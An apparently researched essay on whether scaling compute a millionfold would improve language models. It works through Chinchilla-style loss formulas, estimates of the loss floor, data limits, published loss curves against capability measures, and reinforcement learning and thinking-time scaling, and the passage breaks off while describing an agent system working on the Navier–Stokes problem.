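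### A thousand times the parameters and a thousand times the text

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of about 10^26 FLOP would have 9 × 10^11 parameters and 1.8 × 10^13 tokens. With a million times more compute, both could be a thousand times larger.

1. At the start, the model-size term is 406.4/(9 × 10^11)^0.34, or 0.035, and the data term is 410.7/(1.8 × 10^13)^0.28, or 0.080. The loss is 1.69 + 0.035 + 0.080 = 1.805.
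2. Multiplying N by 1,000 divides the first term by 1,000^0.34, or 10.5, which leaves 0.003. Multiplying D by 1,000 divides the second by 1,000^0.28, or 6.9, which leaves 0.012.
3. The new loss is 1.69 + 0.003 + 0.012 = 1.705.

So the loss falls by 0.10, or 5.5 per cent. But only 0.115 of the original loss was above the floor, and the increase in computing power removes 87 per cent of that. With the corrected constants, the loss falls from 1.880 to 1.823, a reduction of 3.1 per cent in the total and 91 per cent in the part above the floor.

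Sceptics can point to the first percentage. The model's perplexity falls only from 6.1 to 5.5, so the typical probability it gives the right token rises from 16 to 18 per cent. By the same formula, the last millionfold increase, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, reduced the loss eight times as much, from 2.61 to 1.80.

Believers in scale have a good reason to prefer the second percentage. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding random tokens to every text. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount and make each improvement look smaller as a percentage, although the models would be just as good as before. The distance from the floor is therefore a fairer measure than the total. A small percentage drop in the total can also accompany a noticeable difference in performance. Chinchilla's loss on Wikipedia articles was about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's, though Chinchilla's larger training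 set may have included some of the test text. On a broad exam-style test, where this was less of a worry, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.

Still, 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows almost entirely from the exponents. Any other millionfold increase would remove a similar share of whatever loss was left. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) explains the remaining loss by treating text as a collection of patterns, a few very common and most of them rare. A model with limited resources learns the common ones first, and more compute lets it learn rarer ones. The loss then falls as a power law because the frequencies of the patterns follow one. On this account, the 0.10 comes from a huge number of rare patterns. These might be trivial or might include the hardest steps in a proof, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone.

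### How low is the floor?

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The next word is almost certain after "The capital of France is", but nobody, however intelligent, could know what follows "She opened the door and saw". On this interpretation, a model whose loss equals E predicts text as well as possible.

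Nobody knows E very precisely. The original analysis of the Chinchilla experiments put it at 1.69, and the correction put it at 1.82. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.805 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is lower than the corrected formula allows for a run of any size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same experiments again and got 1.91 with the standard formula and 1.85 with its own. The four estimates span 0.22, about twice the total removable loss in the worked example.

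Their own formula changes one assumption. The standard law simply adds the effects of model size and data, so extra text reduces the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, found that increasing both together helps more than this. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the standard law. When they fitted it to a set of their own training runs, k was 0.31 and the floor fell from 1.75 to 1.14. On another group's data, the floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03. They do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable, because a high floor that the loss approaches quickly and a low floor that it approaches slowly can produce nearly the same curve over the range anyone has measured. None of their runs was large enough to show the loss levelling off.

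The prediction depends heavily on the formula. The table applies five fits to the same millionfold increase, using the same N and D wherever a formula needs them. The last two rows are approximate because they use rounded averages of the fitted constants. The percentages are easier to compare than the losses, because loss depends on the text and how a program splits it into tokens.

| Fit | Floor | Loss at 10^26 FLOP | Loss at 10^32 FLOP | Fall in total loss | Share of removable loss |
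| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | None | 1.32 | 0.66 | 50% | 50% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 5.5% | 87% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 3.1% | 91% |
| Videau and colleagues, standard formula | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 4.7% | 89% |
| Videau and colleagues, their formula | 1.14 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 19% | 75% |

The last two rows come from the same training runs, yet one predicts a fall four times as large as the other. There is some reason to prefer the larger figure. Videau and colleagues tested both formulas on three runs of about 10^22 FLOP, at least ten times larger than any they had used for fitting. The standard formula was wrong by 5.2 per cent on average and their own by 0.7 per cent. The standard formula's error after a tenfold increase was as large as the entire fall it predicts for a millionfold increase. On the original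 Chinchilla data, however, the two formulas did about equally well.

The floor also depends on how much the model can read before it makes a prediction. A name that is hard to predict from one paragraph may be obvious to someone who has read the previous chapter. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that more context would remove and a subjective part that would remain. Adding parameters or training text doesn't reduce either part.

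*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) argues that the floor could even be close to zero for models that read long contexts. In any finite collection of text, a long enough passage occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it and the next token is certain. But this shows only that a model could memorise the collection. A new passage can still continue in many ways. Direct measurement has not settled how low the floor is, because estimates of the entropy of language converge extremely slowly as the passages get longer (*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, 2026).

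*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models given only short stretches of text, and puts the floor at 0.593 bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on how a program splits text into tokens. The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so at most 7 per cent of its loss was removable. That is close to the 6.4 per cent in the worked example with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both floors come from extending a curve beyond the data.

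### Sixty times the world's public text

The worked example also assumes that enough text exists. It needs 1.8 × 10^16 tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that there are about 3 × 10^14 tokens of public human text good enough for training, with a 90 per cent interval of 10^14 to 10^15. The example therefore needs about 60 times the estimated stock, or 18 times the top of the interval. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run would use up the stock at 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, only 270 times today's 10^26. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the estimate, projects that developers will be training on nearly all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

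Developers could instead put the remaining compute into a larger model. If the text stops at 3 × 10^14 tokens and the rest of the 10^32 FLOP goes into parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.727. That is a 68 per cent cut in the removable loss, compared with 87 per cent when text is unlimited. But the model would have 185 parameters for every training token, and the formula is unreliable at that ratio, so the true gain would probably be smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because those runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs with similar compute.

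Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but that further passes add less and less until they add nothing. Repetition cannot close the 60-fold gap, because Epoch AI's estimate of the stock already allows for it. Better training methods might help more. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied training with scarce text but plentiful compute. They combined repeated passes and larger models with much stronger safeguards against memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several models. Their best recipe needed about a fifth as much text as the standard one to reach the same loss. However, they used only 200 million tokens, so the saving may not hold at 3 × 10^14.

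Models can also write training text. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, had a model rephrase web pages. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than original text alone, but rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. This suggests that synthetic text can supplement human text but not replace it. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, likewise expect synthetic data to cover only part of the shortage. The number of possible examples is practically unlimited, so the hard part is deciding which ones are worth generating.

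Images, audio and video would add more data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) included them and estimated that the equivalent of 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens would be available by 2030. The top of that range is just enough for the example. It is unclear how much a token of video would reduce the loss on text, and the scaling laws above do not cover it. Data from robots and laboratories is slower to collect because, as Wang and colleagues point out, computing power cannot speed up a chemical reaction.

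Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. They think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by attempting tasks, in simulations and in the real world. Where a program can check the results, as with code or mathematics, such data can teach a model things that were not in the original text. But this is reinforcement learning, and a formula for pretraining loss does not predict its results.

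### Ten orders of magnitude beyond the data

Even with enough text, the prediction would depend on the law holding far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. The Chinchilla measurements cover training runs from 1.4 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude. A run of 10^32 FLOP would be almost ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. Chinchilla, the model trained to test the resulting advice, used about 45 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published loss curves, but no curve comes close to 10^32 FLOP.

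Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how quickly such predictions become uncertain. They fitted the standard formula to each of four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then looked for other values of the constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Two analysts with the same data could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a target needs 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

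Some of that disagreement came from fitting programs that had not found the best values, but better programs would not remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible match but differed 75-fold. A millionfold extrapolation goes more than 3,000 times further than theirs.

These predictions assume that the formula has the right shape, and there are signs that it may not. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the best achievable loss as compute grows, so the smallest and largest thirds of their runs lead to different predictions. Kaplan and colleagues saw a lump in their curve where the best models changed from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer models out of the fit.

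*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2023) collected more dramatic cases. In some, performance got worse with scale before it got better. In others, such as arithmetic, it hardly changed over a long range and then improved sharply. The paper describes these curves with a formula that joins several power laws, each with its own exponent, at smooth breaks. Most of the sharp breaks were in performance on particular tasks, and the pretraining loss of language models has been much steadier. But a break well beyond the largest run may be undetectable in the smaller ones, and the loss could just as easily fall faster after it as slower.

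## Does better prediction make a model more intelligent?

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that a millionfold increase in computing power would lower the loss by about 0.10. Whether that is a large improvement depends on how loss relates to intelligence. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published previously secret loss figures for their models, so researchers can now compare loss with what the models could do.

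### Prediction as compression

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes modern AI's intelligence to the simple process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. On this view, the many other techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence the model already has.

Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good predictor can shorten a file. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a compression program can store that token in about −log2(*p*) bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Anyone with a copy of the model can recover the text by making the same predictions and using them to decode the stored bits. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2, so a model with a lower loss produces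 a smaller file.

Prediction is linked to intelligence because some tokens are hard to predict without working something out. To predict what follows "37 × 48 =", a model has to multiply. To predict the next line of a program, it may have to work out what a function defined 300 lines earlier will return. A model can memorise some of these answers, but it doesn't have enough parameters to memorise them all. At some point a general method for multiplying reduces the loss more than another stored answer would.

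This is a good argument that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent. It is a weaker argument that every improvement in prediction makes a model more intelligent, because loss is an average dominated by common, easy strings. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires real reasoning, and that training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1 to 90 per cent. The model has gone from almost always failing at these steps to almost always succeeding, but the loss has fallen by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. Learning the names of a company's internal files could lower the loss by the same amount.

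### What appeared at which loss

OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 of its models on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. It tested the base versions, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives those for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token.

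| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation and short pieces of code |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Passing many professional exams |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 41% | In o1 and o3, long reasoning before an answer |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | Broader knowledge, without long reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
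| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | "Further transformative capabilities", OpenAI expects |

Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and models that could produce new mathematics. That fall was measured on OpenAI's code, so it is not directly comparable with the fall of 0.10 on general text predicted from a millionfold increase in computing power. But it shows that a change in loss of this size can accompany a very large change in what models do.

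*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities in the table would appear at which loss. Researchers could forecast the loss of a large run fairly well from smaller ones, but they matched abilities to losses only after testing the models. OpenAI's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess, perhaps a good one, based on the pattern so far rather than on the scaling laws.

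The chart is also limited because it plots loss against the date rather than the compute used in training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better data and methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wanted to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

### The steep fall of 2026

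METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in about five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old one.

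The recent speedup in pretraining may be largely a temporary catching up, rather than a permanent change due perhaps to AI helping with the research. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. It then released a model, known internally as Spud, around March 2026, and the company's president described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then scaled up quickly because it already had the computing power and had only lacked a method that worked. If the model at 0.76 dates from about September 2026, the average fall since GPT-4 is only about 0.04 a year, so catching up could account for much of the steep stretch.

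Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December and which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, fits this explanation. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic had less catching up to do, because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Still, better methods across the industry would also be expected to produce some acceleration at both companies, and two curves are too few to settle which explanation is right.

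### Is the measurement sound?

OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small. This matters less for comparing its models than for judging any one of them, because all the models were tested on the same code. An unusually easy passage lowers every model's loss, so it mostly cancels out when the losses are compared. The test code also comes entirely from OpenAI's own codebase, so a model could get better at predicting the company's programming habits without getting better at much else, and a larger sample from that codebase would not fix this.

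The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. A new model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 960 tokens has the same total loss, so its loss per token rises to about 0.95. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the later fall look more sudden. It could not have caused that fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in 2026.

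Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. He argued that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code makes their progress look larger than it is. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the graph but allows that it might.

The best evidence against Ord's worry comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the losses of such models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the study's main result hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes it less likely that code is a badly misleading test. It doesn't rule out a distortion in OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI may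 have changed its mix of training data more than the makers of the open models did.

### Large gains at the same loss

A more serious objection is that the figures, even if correct, don't measure intelligence. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Few people who used both would say that their abilities differed little. Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, released a few months before GPT-5.2, by the length of the software tasks that each could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. GPT-5's tasks were 25 times as long as GPT-4's, compared with a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI therefore achieved nearly as large an improvement with almost no reduction in loss.

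Kaplan makes the same objection using scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. By Faisal's account, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

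o3 differs from GPT-4o mostly in its large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this training, and writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower that loss. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply what it knows.

Kaplan's figures also contain some evidence that lower loss helps. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer comparison because neither used long reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 lower, and it scored ten points higher. Some of those points may have come from other improvements OpenAI made in the nine months between the releases. But the result is what one would expect if better prediction helps when the rest of the training method stays roughly the same, and if reinforcement learning is a separate way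 to improve a model.

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula of this form:

score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Here *c* is how much the score rises each year among models with the same loss. The estimate is 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second (interval 35 to 75 per cent), so progress might have continued at about half speed if developers had stopped improving their base models' predictions.

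That estimate is useful, but there are reasons not to treat it as a constant. The formula uses the release date to represent everything that improved over those 18 months, including training on the outputs of stronger models, which was possible only because someone had built those models. The study also includes only models that already had reasoning training, so it misses the large gain when developers first introduced it. Between GPT-4o and o3, released about eleven months apart, the score rose by 22 points with no change in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models at all.

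In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index showed a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ both in how well their base models predict and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. Models can write as much as they need on both indexes, so both abilities affect their scores. From 2024 to 2025 OpenAI's models improved mostly in their use of extra tokens, and the scores rose while the loss stood still. METR's hypothesis is that in 2026 prediction improved faster and the use of extra tokens improved more slowly, which could have kept the scores on their old trend.

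Ivanov gives an extreme example of a model whose loss doesn't reflect its ability. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has an infinite loss, because Z does occur in text, but it could be as capable as you like in every other respect.

### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In one example, the accuracy of GPT-3 models on three-digit addition stayed close to zero as the models grew, until it rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

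Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^5. When only a perfect answer counts, the score therefore goes from 3 per cent to 17 to 59 as *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

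This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because often only a perfect answer is useful. A proof of 1,000 steps, for example, fails if one step is false. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has about one chance in 23,000 of completing the proof without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has better than one chance in three. A mathematician would see the model suddenly begin to prove theorems, even though its error per step had fallen gradually.

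Later work found that scoring explains only part of the effect. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them throughout training. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. This threshold was about the same for small and large models, and it still appeared when the researchers scored the tasks with smooth measures.

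That result supports Pachocki's use of loss because it suggests that loss predicts ability better than model size does. But all of Du's models shared the same data, tokenizer and design, and none had the reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o. Loss is therefore a good guide to which models are more capable within one family of base models. Du still had to find the thresholds by testing, so a developer who knew what loss a 10^32 FLOP run would reach would not know what the model could do.

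### Can anyone measure "closer"?

All of these comparisons assume that there is some quantity of ability for loss to track. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most developed attempt to supply one. No single test works for long, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. The index gets round this by placing tests and models on the same scale:

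expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit the results of many models on many tests. It can then estimate C for a new model, even if that model has taken only some of the tests.

For a test with a difficulty of 140 and s equal to 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50 per cent, a model at 150 should score 73 per cent, and a model at 160 should score 88 per cent. The steps from 140 to 150 and from 150 to 160 are the same size on this scale, but nobody has shown that they are equal gains in ability. Their sizes depend on the shape of the formula, and a different curve could fit the same results about as well while making one step larger and the other smaller. IQ has the same problem. Someone with an IQ of 100 is 15 points above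 someone at 85 and 15 points below someone at 115, but this doesn't establish that the two differences in intelligence are equal.

The choice of tests affects the scale too. Researchers write new tests where current models fail and drop those that models have mastered, so the index partly reflects what test makers found interesting at the time. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task.

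Measuring AI by task length has the advantage of using real units, but equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. METR's "50 per cent time horizon" is the time that people need for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ very little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent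 in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons.

The lack of an agreed scale makes it hard to say whether progress has sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong user notes that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. This acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and may have been the same gain from reasoning training arriving later. OpenAI's loss accelerated only in 2026. Rescaling the vertical axis can turn a straight line into a curve or a curve into a straight line, so claims about acceleration and diminishing returns both depend on a choice of scale that nobody has justified. The problem is getting worse for the most capable models. METR's quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and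 colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

It is much easier to tell which of two models is more capable than to measure the gap between them. If a new model can do nearly everything that an old one could and many things that it couldn't, the new one is more capable on any reasonable scale. In that limited sense, AI has clearly moved towards human performance since GPT-3.5. But people can't say that it has covered 60 per cent of the way, or that the next tenfold increase in computing power will bring half as much progress as the last.

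*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) is an example of how using a test score to measure AI's distance from general intelligence can go wrong. Shukla plotted models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, against their training compute. He treated 90 per cent as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence and fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95 per cent. On this curve, a training run of 10^32 FLOP would score barely higher than one of 10^26. Shukla concluded that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

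But accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so every curve of this kind must flatten, even if the models keep becoming more capable. Shukla's curve also flattens too early, because it uses the wrong exponent for compute. Shukla took 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters. When developers increase parameters and text together, parameters grow only as the square root of compute, so the matching exponent for compute is about 0.17.

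Percentages near the top of a test are misleading, because going from 90 to 99 per cent adds only nine points but removes nine-tenths of the mistakes. Shukla's threshold also suggests that MMLU-Pro is the wrong measure of general intelligence. By his account, the best models of 2025 had already reached about 90 per cent, and he did not think they were generally intelligent. Models have since begun to produce new research mathematics, but their MMLU-Pro scores could rise by at most ten points to reflect that improvement.

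## What could the extra computing power do besides pretrain larger models?

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores far higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI got most of that gain by using compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Developers could use a million times more compute the same way. They could also run more copies of a model, do more research experiments, or search for new kinds of system. The formulas for pretraining loss don't cover any of these uses.

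### Practice and thinking time

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems, and habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, become more common. This takes a lot of compute because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining it learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning an attempt of 10,000 tokens may yield only a single pass or fail. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

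More test-time compute allows a longer chain of reasoning, which lets the model break a problem into steps, try several approaches and notice mistakes.

OpenAI has published charts of both effects for o1 and o3, plotting accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, against the logarithm of compute. The points lie close to a straight line, which Ord takes to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The last column of the table converts his readings from the charts into odds (80 per cent accuracy is odds of four to one) and gives the growth in those odds for each tenfold increase in compute.

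| What OpenAI increased | Increase | Accuracy on the AIME | Odds multiplied, per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and then o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 2.1 |
| Thinking time, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 4.0 |

So ten times more reinforcement learning doubles the odds of a right answer, and ten times more thinking quadruples them. If that continued through six tenfold increases, a millionfold in total, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds by 2^6, or 64, and thinking time by 4^6, or 4,096. A model that solves 1 per cent of some set of hard problems would solve 39 per cent with the extra reinforcement learning, or 98 per cent with the extra thinking time. But nobody has measured either trend over close to that range, and Ord notes that some models stop improving on some tests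 well before 80 per cent.

Ord also tried to compare these gains with those from pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching such a step with thinking time takes about 1,000 times more of it. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time, so matching a step that way would take a millionfold increase. By these estimates, a millionfold increase would bring three GPT-sized steps if used for pretraining, two for thinking time, and one for reinforcement learning.

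Developers have so far been able to scale up reinforcement learning at relatively little extra cost because they began with so little of it. In the first reasoning models, it added perhaps 1 per cent to the cost of training. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased the compute used for it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost. They can't repeat this, because once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

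The comparison with pretraining is the weakest part of Ord's analysis, because it multiplies two rough exchange rates, and the charts behind one of them come from a single company. Other tests give some support. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as expected from the AIME curves. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, although Ord had to infer how much extra training it received.

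Ord concludes that longer thinking gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. Most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought. When Anthropic turned Sonnet 3.6 into a reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, the new model scored only slightly higher when it wrote the same amount, and much higher when it wrote about 30 times as much. But reinforcement learning is what enabled it to use the extra length. A person who can work on a proof for a month without losing track of the argument has an ability that someone who gives up after an hour lacks, and it seems odd not to count that ability as part of intelligence.

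*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2026) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to look for scaling laws in reinforcement learning. The study fitted S-shaped curves to performance, which level off at a ceiling. Some training recipes had higher ceilings than others, while many smaller choices only changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A millionfold increase in computing power would therefore be largely wasted on a poor recipe. Assuming each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the entire study took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of one large training run in 2026. Its curves therefore provide little evidence about what happens at 10^32 FLOP.

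Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimated that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent, beginning in October 2024.

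All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check. If Ord's estimate is right, the acceleration also coincided with a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning that cost almost nothing, so that acceleration is a poor guide to what the next millionfold increase would bring.

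### Ten thousand agents

More compute can also run more copies of the same model. The most striking example so far is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts out moving smoothly can reach speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

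OpenAI used a system of agents, copies of a model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and send one another messages. The work went roughly as follows:

1. On 1 September OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force.
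3. OpenAI's researchers moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them this result.
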